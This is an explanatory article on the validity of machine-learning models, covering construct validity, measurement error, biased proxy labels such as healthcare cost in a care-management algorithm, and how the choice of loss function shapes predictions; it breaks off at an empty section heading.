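# Internal and external validity of AI models: how optimising a metric can diverge from the reality a model is meant to represent

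## What it means for a model to be valid

An AI model is a mathematical function that takes in data and returns an output, such as a prediction, a category, a rating or a passage of text. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs match a body of examples as closely as the procedure can get them. Developers then publish a score for how close the match is, and hospitals, schools and companies decide whether to rely on the model based partly on that score.

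A model is valid to the extent that evidence supports the claims people make about it. Researchers took the term from psychological testing and the study of experiments, along with the distinction between internal validity, which concerns the setting where something was built and tested, and external validity, which concerns other settings. Training an AI model minimises one number, which is a proxy for something in the world, such as a patient's need for care or the usefulness of an answer. That number can improve while the model represents what it stands for no better, or worse.

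### From construct to claim

A thermometer is a simple example of the problem. A nurse uses an oral thermometer to estimate a patient's body temperature, and the reading is usually a good proxy. But if the patient has just drunk hot tea, the thermometer correctly measures the temperature of a mouth that is temporarily hotter than the rest of the body, so the reading wrongly suggests a fever.

Suppose a school wants to know how well its pupils write. Writing ability is a *construct*, something we want to know about but cannot observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume shows in test performance. The school can observe the pupils' essays and the marks that teachers give them. The marks are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct.

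A school might want software to mark essays. *Addressing Threats to Validity in Supervised Machine Learning* (Anglin, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Human graders rate a set of essays, and researchers randomly split the rated essays into a training set and a test set. The model learns a relationship between features of the essays and the ratings in the training set. The researchers then compare the model's ratings with the human ratings in the test set. From the result, they and their readers infer whether schools should use the software.

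The teacher's mark is the *target variable*, also called the label: the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. The *loss function* is the formula that scores each error in training, and training makes its average small. A common choice is the squared error:

L = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Here xᵢ is an essay, yᵢ is the teacher's mark for it, f(xᵢ) is the model's mark, and n is the number of essays. If the teacher gave two essays 70 and 80 and the model gives them 64 and 82, the errors are 6 and 2, their squares are 36 and 4, and the loss L is the mean of those squares, 20. Training changes f to reduce L.

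*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) traces the method to the Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957 to sort images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. Whenever it misclassified an image, it slightly adjusted the coefficients of its formula. Researchers now regard that rule as one case of the stochastic gradient method, which is still used for most training in machine learning. The method takes many small steps, each of which lowers the loss a little on some of the examples. The result is the *trained model*.

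The formula for L contains essays, marks and the model's predictions of the marks, but not writing ability itself, so training cannot recover anything the marks leave out. Anglin likewise argues that an algorithm trained on human labels can at best learn to replicate the human judgments. She therefore separates two places where the measurement of a construct can fail. Here, the marks may misrepresent writing ability, and the model may lose what the marks did capture.

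The *evaluation metric* is the number people use to judge a trained model, and it may differ from the loss. For example, a school might care about the share of test essays that the software scores within five points of the teacher's mark, even though training minimised squared error. A fixed dataset and a metric together form a *benchmark* when many developers use them to compare models and treat the results as a sign of progress on some wider task.

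The last element is the *claim*, for instance that the software measures writing ability well enough to mark the school-leaving examination. This goes well beyond the metric. The claim is about writing ability rather than marks, and it also covers next year's pupils and an examination they will prepare for, perhaps knowing that software will read their essays.

### Measurement: numbers, errors and constructs

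In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as the loudness of a tone. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what measurement meant. In response, Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, defined measurement broadly as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Numbers can represent the world because some relations among numbers match relations among things, and the rule for assigning the numbers determines which relations match.

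Stevens sorted scales by that criterion. On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, preserves order. An interval scale also makes equal differences meaningful, and a ratio scale has a true zero, as length does. Celsius temperature is an interval scale, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F, and the ratio is no longer two to one.

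School marks are probably closer to an ordinal scale. An 80 is better than a 70, but nobody has shown that the distance between them equals the distance from 50 to 60. Stevens pointed out that averages on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal, though he did not want to forbid them because they often give useful results in practice. Training with squared loss also assumes equal steps, since a ten-point error adds 100 to the loss anywhere on the scale.

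A rule for assigning numbers can be consistent and still produce numbers that mean little. Measurement theory therefore distinguishes *reliability*, which is how far repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result, from *construct validity*, which is how far a measure reflects the construct that its users say it measures. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021), which brought these ideas into the debate on fair algorithms, gives an example of low reliability. Many American school districts use "value-added" models, which rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. One such model gave Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, 6 points out of 100 in one year and 96 in the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

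The standard way to write down a measurement with its error is

X = T + E

where X is the observed value, T the true value and E the error. Jacobs and Wallach use the same equation, in other letters, for a person's height. Someone who measures a friend several times with a ruler gets slightly different readings, because the ruler tilts or the eye slips. If such errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. This is random error. Systematic error behaves differently. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, and that men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles does not cancel the exaggeration. Campbell, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, traced the distinction to older research on perception, which spoke of "constant error" for bias and "variable error" for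 unreliability.

The error E has a systematic part b and a random part e, so E = b + e. Suppose a pupil's essay deserves 60, and three teachers give it 57, 62 and 61. The average is 60. Now suppose the essay is long and each teacher adds five points for length. The marks become 62, 67 and 66, and the average rises to 65. It would stay near 65 even if the school added more teachers with the same habit. The teachers agree with one another as closely as before, so the marks are just as reliable, but their average is five points too high.

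The two kinds of error also have different effects on a model that learns from the marks. Given enough essays, the function that makes the squared loss smallest returns the average mark for essays with the same features x:

f*(x) = average of T at x + average of b at x

Random errors in the teachers' marks average out, provided they are unrelated to the features. They slow learning, and they reduce accuracy when data are scarce, but they do not bias the model. Systematic errors do. If teachers reward length and the model can detect it, the model learns to give longer essays higher marks, and it reproduces the teachers' bias more exactly as its loss falls. Test essays marked by the same teachers cannot reveal the fault.

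Nobody can observe a construct directly, so people have to use other evidence to judge whether a measure reflects it. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this with the thermometer. People first judged heat by touch. They came to accept mercury's expansion as a measure of heat, although a column of mercury does not look like one, because it matched felt heat, different observers read it alike, and it revealed regularities that touch could not, such as the nearly constant melting point of a given material. The kinetic theory of heat later explained why mercury expands. By then, the thermometer was more trustworthy than the sense of touch against which people had first checked it.

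Cronbach and Meehl gave a similar example, the intelligence test of the French psychologist Alfred Binet. People first trusted it because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments of pupils. Later, when a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists believed the test and looked for something that had misled the teachers or held the child back. The parallel is imperfect because no theory explains a child's answers as exactly as the kinetic theory explains mercury. Still, the example shows that a measure can come to deserve more trust than the criterion first used to validate it, and that this takes several kinds of evidence.

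*Content* evidence concerns whether the tasks in a test are a fair sample of everything the tester cares about. A writing exam that consists only of letters of complaint, for example, covers little of what writing involves.

*Convergent* evidence comes from agreement with other, already trusted measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach mention Sarah Wysocki, a teacher who received a low score from a value-added model although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents all thought highly of her. *Discriminant* evidence comes from scores that do not correlate with things unrelated to the construct. Essay marks that rise and fall with the neatness of the handwriting fail this test.

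*Predictive* evidence shows that scores predict other things the construct should be related to, such as how well the pupils later write at work. Jacobs and Wallach warn against confusing this with prediction in the machine-learning sense. Software can reproduce the teachers' marks on unseen essays even if those marks don't predict how well the pupils write elsewhere.

Cronbach and Meehl used an invented example to show how such evidence accumulates. A test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. Using the test to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what it measures. But a claim that it measures proneness to anxiety must be weighed against rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Further studies find that scores correlate 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fellow students' ratings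 of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A measure of ambition should have correlated with class and career aims, so the pattern of correlations, rather than any single one, supports the anxiety interpretation.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, grouped all these kinds of evidence under construct validity. He held that this validity belongs to the interpretation of a score rather than to the test itself, which is still disputed. He also named two ways a measure can fail. *Construct underrepresentation* means that a test is too narrow and misses part of what it should cover. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that the scores also reflect something else. For example, a history test written in difficult prose gives poor readers lower marks than their knowledge of history deserves. Scores can also be too high, when stray clues in the questions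 let some people answer correctly without the ability being tested.

*Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) retells the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in 1911 that the horse was responding to slight, unintended cues from people about when to start and stop. People had wrongly inferred from its correct answers that it could calculate. In machine learning, such a cue is called a *shortcut*, a signal that predicts the label in the available data but isn't part of the phenomenon being modelled.

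### Four meanings of "internal validity"

The vocabulary so far comes from testing, but "internal" and "external" come from experiments. Campbell introduced the pair in 1957, and *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) gave it its best-known form. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment. External validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to.

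Suppose a school gives its pupils feedback software in September and their essays are better in June. The software may have caused the improvement, but the pupils are also nine months older, a new teacher may have arrived, and the weakest writers may have left before June. Campbell and Stanley listed eight classes of such rival explanations and called internal validity the minimum without which no experiment can be interpreted. External validity concerns whether the software would also help pupils at another school. Shadish and colleagues give the example of a preschool programme that raised the reading scores of poor Black children in Memphis in the 1980s, and ask whether a partly similar programme would raise the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas today.

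By 1979 Campbell and his colleague Thomas Cook had divided validity into four types. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether two things vary together, and internal validity concerns whether one causes the other. Construct validity concerns what the measures represent, and external validity concerns how far the finding extends. Shadish and colleagues kept these four types and defined validity in general as the approximate truth of an inference. Their use of "internal" is therefore narrow and does not cover whether a measure reflects its construct.

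Anglin applies the four types of validity to machine learning and keeps internal validity as a question about cause and effect. In her account, the question arises when a researcher uses software's marks to estimate the effect of a teaching programme, or treats the features that predict good marks as causes of good writing, but not when the software is used only to predict marks.

Other AI researchers draw the boundary between internal and external validity differently. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation failures across machine learning. It distinguishes a "learning problem" (a dataset and a metric) from a "task", an abstract problem such as image classification that the dataset should exemplify. The paper uses internal validity to cover faults within a single learning problem, such as test examples that also appear in the training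 data. External validity covers the relation between the learning problem and the wider task, so a metric or dataset that fits the task badly counts as an external fault.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, cite Liao and colleagues for the distinction between internal and external validity and define it differently. They say a test lacks internal validity if it captures only part of the construct it is meant to measure, and lacks external validity if it fully captures the phenomenon in one instance but gives no basis for conclusions about new situations.

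A fourth usage comes from clinical prediction, the branch of medical research that builds models to estimate a patient's risk of disease or death. There, "internal validation" is a procedure in which researchers test the model on patients from the same population that supplied the training data, either by setting some patients aside or by drawing repeated samples. "External validation" means testing the model on patients from another hospital, region or period.

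These usages can give conflicting verdicts on the same model. Suppose essay-marking software is trained on marks that reward grammar and length but ignore the quality of the argument, and it reproduces such marks very closely for pupils at the same school. Shadish and colleagues would call this a failure of construct validity; internal validity would not apply, because nobody has made a causal claim. Liao and colleagues would class the fault as external, because it lies between the dataset and the task. Under Weidinger and colleagues' definition, it is internal. A clinical researcher, following that field's conventions, would report a successful internal validation. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that a model "has internal validity" until they know which tradition its author belongs to.

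### The terms as used here

Here *internal validity* means whether a model and its score support what people claim about them in the setting where the model was built and tested. This is broader than Campbell's term because it includes construct validity and applies to predictions as well as causal claims. The broader sense is useful because a model can fail to represent its construct even in its original setting. The essay software, for example, is already wrong about writing in the school that trained it. The broader term is somewhat less precise, so questions specifically about cause and effect are identified as such.

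*External validity* is the extent to which claims about a model hold for other people, places, times and uses. A common reason it fails is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to develop the model and the data it receives in use. Another is a difference in *socio-technical conditions*, meaning the people, organisations, routines, incentives and rules that surround the model's use. For example, essay-marking software has a different role when a teacher checks every mark than when the marks go straight to a university.

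Campbell and Stanley thought internal and external validity were often at odds, because the controls that make an experiment clean can also make it unlike ordinary life. *A New Way to Think About Internal and External Validity* argues that, in the more important senses of the terms, the two rise and fall together. Both patterns are plausible for AI models. A narrow, tidy dataset makes a score easier to interpret but harder to apply elsewhere, which fits the trade-off. The two kinds of validity fail together when a model learns to grade essays by counting words. It is measuring the wrong thing even in the school it was trained on, but people will probably notice only when it is used in another school, where good essays happen to be short.

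Two more terms describe how training and use can make a score stop reflecting what it is meant to measure. *Underspecification* means that many different models fit the training and test data equally well, so we cannot tell from the score which of them has learned the phenomenon. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. The table shows where these failures occur in the chain, using the essay software as the example.

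| Link in the chain | What can go wrong | In the essay software | Validity at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct to target variable | The label is biased, noisy or too narrow | Teachers reward length and overlook argument | Internal |
| Target variable to loss function | The formula weighs errors differently from the people affected | A ten-point miss costs the same at the pass mark as at the top of the scale | Internal |
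| Loss function to trained model | Shortcuts; underspecification; Goodhart's law in training | The model counts long words | Internal, though often visible only elsewhere |
| Trained model to evaluation metric | The score overstates performance, even on the label | Some test essays also appear in the training set | Internal |
| Evaluation metric to claim | Distribution shift | Pupils in another school write in another style | External |
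| Claim to use | Socio-technical conditions change; Goodhart's law in use | Pupils pad their essays to please the software | External |

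## How a phenomenon becomes a target variable

The school in the essay example already had a label, because its teachers mark essays anyway. Most developers also rely on records kept for another purpose, such as insurance claims, court files or school registers, which they search for a quantity close to the construct they want to predict. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) sets out the construct and the target variable for eight systems that organisations use to make decisions about people. The table shows five of them.

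| System | Construct | Target variable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Risk a defendant poses before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Release and bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child welfare) | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| HireVue (recruitment) | Job performance | Success in the job after joining | Whom to interview or hire |
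| Upstart (lending) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to lend, and at what rate |
| ImpactPro (healthcare) | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whom to place in a programme for high-risk patients |

The targets also depend on what other people do. Re-arrest, for example, depends on the police, who never catch some offenders and arrest some innocent people. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites a large body of research that finds racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates. A model that predicts re-arrest well can therefore still predict reoffending badly.

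### The label as a measurement

For a label that comes from administrative records, the equation for measurement error in the previous section needs one more term:

Y = g(N, A, e)

Y is the recorded label, N is the construct (say, a patient's need for care), A stands for other things that affect the record (say, access to care), and e is random noise. The function g is the *measurement model*. Anyone who uses a proxy assumes such a model, usually without writing it down. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of Britain's Universal Credit benefit, which measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month period. Someone who received a £1,000 salary on 30 March and the next on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive less benefit. The designers had assumed that the wages paid in a month equal the wages earned for one month.

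As with the teachers' marks, random noise in the label mainly makes estimates less precise. Suppose that yearly costs for patients with the same features scatter around their average with a standard deviation σ of $3,000. An average over n patients has a standard error of σ/√n, which is $300 for 100 patients and $30 for 10,000, so noise affects estimates for small groups most. Noise also makes a model look worse than it is, since even a perfect estimate of the average cost will typically miss an individual patient's bill by about $3,000.

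If A differs between groups, people with the same need get different labels on average. Like the teachers' bonus for length, this error can't be corrected by adding more records or detected by testing against the same label.

### Equal need, unequal access

Suppose two groups of patients have the same range of needs, and that

recorded cost = 1,000 × need × access

Access is 1.0 in the first group and 0.8 in the second, perhaps because the second group lives farther from a clinic. A patient with a need of 10 costs $10,000 in the first group and $8,000 in the second. A hospital offers extra care to everyone whose predicted cost is at least $9,000, and its model predicts cost perfectly.

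Patients in the first group qualify at a need of 9,000 / (1,000 × 1.0) = 9, and those in the second at 9,000 / (1,000 × 0.8) = 11.25. A patient in the second group with a need of 11 is not admitted, while a healthier patient in the first group can be. If needs are spread evenly from 0 to 15 in both groups, the hospital admits 40% of the first group and 25% of the second.

An audit that compared predicted with actual costs would find no fault, because patients predicted to cost $9,000 do cost $9,000 in either group. The cost records alone cannot reveal the problem either. An $8,000 bill may come from a need of 8 with full access or a need of 10 with poor access, so somebody has to measure need another way.

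### The care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

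The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the algorithm's scores, the insurance claims it used as inputs, and the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. They also knew what the algorithm was trained to predict, which outsiders rarely know about commercial software. It used one year's claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next, and its inputs excluded race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

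Among patients at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. The number of diagnoses is also a proxy, since people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer of them, which would tend to hide part of the gap. The laboratory results and blood pressure readings are therefore a valuable second measure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

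To see how the gap affected admission, the researchers simulated an algorithm without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The proportion of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Yet the algorithm predicted cost, its label, about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The relationship between cost and health, however, differed between the groups. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, with less spent on surgery and specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance,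 so lack of cover cannot explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination, and distrust of the health system as possible causes, but their data do not show how much each contributes.

They then trained three new models in the same way but on different labels, and tested them on a held-out third of the data. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

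| Label in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best and the others reasonably well. The proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last, but a developer who looked only at accuracy might have thought the choice of label unimportant. Doctors' discretion made much less difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from within each band of scores.

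The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, but weaker evidence about patients' welfare. The new index was partly built to predict health and was tested on a measure of health, and nobody had yet shown that patients did better under it.

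These findings describe one product in the 2010s. Wang and colleagues, who identify it as ImpactPro, still listed healthcare costs as its target in 2023. They limited their cases to systems in use.

### Other ways a proxy label fails

Later work placed unequal access among several faults that a label can have. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, drew a causal diagram of how training data for decision-making tools come about, and identified five sources of "target variable bias". One is outcome measurement error, a systematic difference between the construct and its proxy, as with cost and need. The other four arise when earlier decisions influenced the outcomes in the records:

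- **Intervention effects.** People who received help did better because of it, so the records understate their risk. Wang and colleagues cite an algorithm that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of returning to hospital. Hospitals had been sending asthma patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment.
- **Selective labels.** The outcome exists only for some people. A court can learn whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if a judge grants bail.
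- **Selection bias.** Earlier decision-makers favoured some kinds of people, who are then over-represented in the outcome data.
- **Confounding.** Decision-makers acted on something that never entered the records, such as what a social worker heard on the telephone, and it also affected the outcome.

Guerdan and colleagues propose that developers treat modelling as two steps. In the measurement step they form an estimate of the construct from what is in the records,

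Ŷ* = F(X, D, Y)

where X is the features, D the past decisions and Y the proxy. In the prediction step they train a model to predict Ŷ* from X. Held-out data can test the second step in the ordinary way. They cannot test F, because nobody has observed the construct, so F rests on assumptions that need other evidence.

The most common choice is to let F return Y unchanged, which treats the proxy as the construct. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of predictive models, and found that 66 did this and also assumed that people and model saw the same information and that decisions did not affect outcomes. These assumptions are harmless in an experiment on counting jelly beans, where the true number is known and no decision changes it. But such an experiment gives little guidance on how a social worker should treat a risk score when she has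 reason to doubt the label it predicts.

One check they recommend needs no data. In the "Oracle Test", which Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues introduced in work on child welfare, developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and list the problems that would remain. In the hospital example above, the cost model made no errors and the threshold was still unfair. Another check is to train on one proxy and test against others. Coston and colleagues report a case in which this supported the proxy. The Allegheny tool's score for a child's risk of removal from home also identified children with a higher risk of a later emergency visit or hospital stay because of injury. Hospital records come from outside the child welfare agency, so the agreement is some evidence for the proxy, though only for harm serious enough to bring a child to hospital.

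### How data scientists choose a target

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, and found that they largely started with the data they had and adjusted the target variable until it was usable. The textbook approach is to start with a construct and design an instrument to measure it. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand.

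The interviewees weighed validity against predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a target would require, and how easily its definition would transfer to other places. They were more flexible about validity than about performance. One would continue with a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Nobody described a comparable cut-off for validity, and interviewees accepted lower validity when the stakes seemed low or a better measure would require too many resources. Guerdan and colleagues think this difference is probably because performance comes as a single number, while validity requires several kinds of evidence.

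Researchers may choose a target because it is easy to predict. One interviewee wanted to forecast complications of diabetes and began with heart disease, but it was hard to predict, so they switched to kidney function. Some of the model's inputs were kidney measurements closely related to the definition of the new outcome, so it was unclear how much the model was really predicting. The interviewee accepted this because the project's purpose was to demonstrate a method, and said they would have been stricter in a clinic.

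Other adjustments improved the target. A data scientist working on animal diseases revised a definition over 20 to 30 rounds with vets, who checked clinical notes for animals that the current version had misclassified. Another wanted to know whether changes to a mathematics platform helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a few schools. They used pupils' work on an early lesson as a substitute and checked it against the scores they had.

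One study defined first-year students' "work ethic" as the gap between their actual grades and the grades predicted by their admission tests. Students with low scores on this measure were more willing to copy homework, and the scores also predicted who stayed on and graduated. This is evidence that the measure has predictive value, but illness or a paid job could also push grades below the prediction.

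In one project, a model accurately predicted the results of tests for coeliac disease. The clinic wanted to screen everyone, but the labels came only from patients who already looked ill, because doctors had tested no one else. The problem did not show up in the accuracy score, and the team ended the project after finding no way around it.

The interviews cannot show how common these practices are, because they covered only fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks. They are still evidence against the view that data scientists ignore validity, since most interviewees thought about it, but without the formal vocabulary.

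### When a good forecast is enough

Some decisions may need only a forecast of a recorded outcome. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer argued in 2015 that many policy decisions are of this kind, which they called "prediction policy problems". They gave the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who only needs to know whether it will rain.

The umbrella case works because it meets several conditions. Weather stations record rain itself rather than a proxy, and they record it whether or not anyone has an umbrella. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. Everybody knows what an umbrella does in the rain, so the value of taking one follows from the forecast. A policy decision has to meet the same conditions, at least roughly, before accuracy on the label can justify it.

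Human judgment is inconsistent and its aims are often vague, but choosing a target variable makes the aim explicit, so others can criticise it. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the care-management algorithm, and largely correct it, because its target was explicit. A recorded outcome can also be a better label than an expert's opinion. If doctors miss some signs of disease in medical scans, a model trained on their readings will learn to miss them too, but a model trained on which patients later fell ill may learn to detect them.

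Wang and colleagues reply that few real problems resemble the umbrella. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. From a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, they compiled 47 examples and studied eight in detail. They say they found no problem where one could choose the best intervention without considering cause and effect. For example, a model may correctly predict that two students will leave college, one because of poor marks and the other because of a move to another city. Tutoring might keep the first but probably not the second. A similar difficulty arises in Kleinberg and colleagues' main example, whether to perform hip or knee replacements. A surgeon can use a forecast of early death to identify patients who would not live to benefit,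 but not to estimate how much the operation would help the others.

Wang and colleagues' second objection is that the target variable differs from the construct it stands for. Social scientists often use imperfect proxies too, but generally to describe groups. When a model is used to make decisions about individuals, the same error can cost someone a job or keep them in jail. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards.

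Wang and colleagues' argument is most convincing for decisions like those in their sample. They chose the eight systems because the decisions were serious and the systems widely used, and they mark much of the evidence against these systems as partial or circumstantial. They accept that a travel agency may reasonably predict who is about to book a holiday. The two sides also judge predictions by different standards. Wang and colleagues ask whether a prediction identifies the best intervention, but a prediction that doesn't can still improve on the rule or hurried judgment it replaces.

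Settling which is true of a given system requires evidence about the effects of the decisions. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) likewise argues that these systems should be built and deployed with a focus on intervention, rather than treating prediction tasks in isolation. For the care-management programme, that would mean finding out which patients stayed healthier because they joined it. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this is the harder problem, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. That assumption would remain untested even with a better label for need.

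## What a loss function keeps and discards

A better label corrected most of the bias in the care-management algorithm. But developers with a good label must still choose a formula for scoring errors, and models trained on the same data can give very different answers depending on the formula.

Training minimises the average loss,

R(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the loss on one example. If ℓ is the squared difference between prediction and label, R is the formula from the essay example. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, define a benchmark score in the same way, as the average of a metric over the test examples. An average replaces n separate errors with one number, so it cannot show where the errors fall.

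### Mean, median, most likely class or probability

Features seldom determine an outcome completely. Of a hundred days that have the same features in a weather model, some turn out wet and others dry. If the model must give one answer for all of them, the best answer depends on the loss function.

Under squared error it is the mean. Write m for the mean of the outcomes Y. Then

average of (Y − a)² = average of (Y − m)² + (m − a)²

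because deviations from the mean cancel out. The choice of a does not affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero when a = m.

Under absolute error, |Y − a|, the best answer is the median. A small increase in a reduces the error for every outcome above it and increases the error by the same amount for every outcome below it, so raising a helps as long as more than half of the outcomes lie above it.

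Zero-one loss, which suits classification, is 0 if the predicted class is right and 1 if it is wrong. The average loss from predicting class a is the probability that a is wrong, 1 − P(Y = a), which is lowest when a is the most likely class.

Log loss applies to models that return a probability q instead of a single outcome. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the event's true probability is p, the average loss is

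−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. Statisticians call this loss a proper scoring rule because, on average, no forecast scores better than the true probabilities.

Suppose there is a 90% chance of no rain tomorrow and a 10% chance of 50 mm. The table compares three forecasts.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Chance of being wrong |
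|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 250 | 5 | 10% |
| 5 mm | 225 | 9 | 100% |
| 50 mm | 2,250 | 45 | 90% |

Squared error is smallest for a forecast of 5 mm, an amount that never falls. Absolute error and zero-one loss are smallest for a forecast of no rain, which gives no warning of a possible flood. A model trained with log loss would predict a 10% chance of rain. Its average loss would be 0.33, compared with 0.47 if it predicted 1% and 0.69 if it predicted 50%.

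The forecast of 5 mm is still useful to a reservoir manager, who can add up a hundred such forecasts and get 500 mm, which is about what will fall. It is much less useful to someone deciding whether to clear the drains tonight.

### Rare cases, unequal costs and rankings

Averaging over examples hides errors that are large but rare. Suppose a weather service tests two models on 1,000 days, 10 of them stormy. Model A has an average squared error of 1 on ordinary days and 50 on stormy days, while model B has 2 on ordinary days and 10 on stormy days. Over all 1,000 days, A averages (990 × 1 + 10 × 50)/1,000 = 1.49 and B averages 2.08. A has the better score, although its squared error on stormy days is five times as large as B's.

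The same arithmetic applies to small groups of people. If a diagnostic model is wrong for 20% of a minority that makes up 5% of patients, and for 4% of everyone else, its overall error rate is only 4.8%. Separate error rates for each group would reveal the difference, provided the test data record each patient's group and include enough patients from each.

The usual losses also penalise overestimates and underestimates equally. Energy companies use sunshine forecasts to plan how much backup power they need. If they overestimate the sunshine, they may run short of electricity, whereas an underestimate leaves them with a surplus. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore suggest a metric that penalises overestimates of solar radiation more heavily.

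If the penalty is u for each unit of underestimate and o for each unit of overestimate, the best forecast is the value with a share u/(u + o) of outcomes below it, by the argument used for the median. Equal penalties give the median. In the rain example, if u is 19 and o is 1 per millimetre, the share is 95% and the best forecast is 50 mm. Its average loss is 45, compared with 95 for a forecast of zero. The best forecast for the same weather can therefore be 0, 5 or 50 mm, depending on the loss function.

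Ranking metrics discard the size of the predictions. AUC, the ranking metric from the previous section, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Dividing all of a model's probabilities by ten would leave its AUC unchanged, but an 80% chance of flooding would become 8%. The model would no longer be *calibrated*. When a calibrated model gives events a 30% chance, they happen about 30% of the time.

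Calibration matters because people act when a probability passes a particular threshold. A precaution that costs £1,000 and prevents £30,000 of damage is worth taking when the chance of a flood exceeds 1 in 30. A town that applied this rule to the rescaled probabilities would often leave its barriers down when it should raise them. AUC would not reveal the problem, because it summarises performance over all thresholds and the town uses only one.

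### Why AI weather forecasts are too smooth

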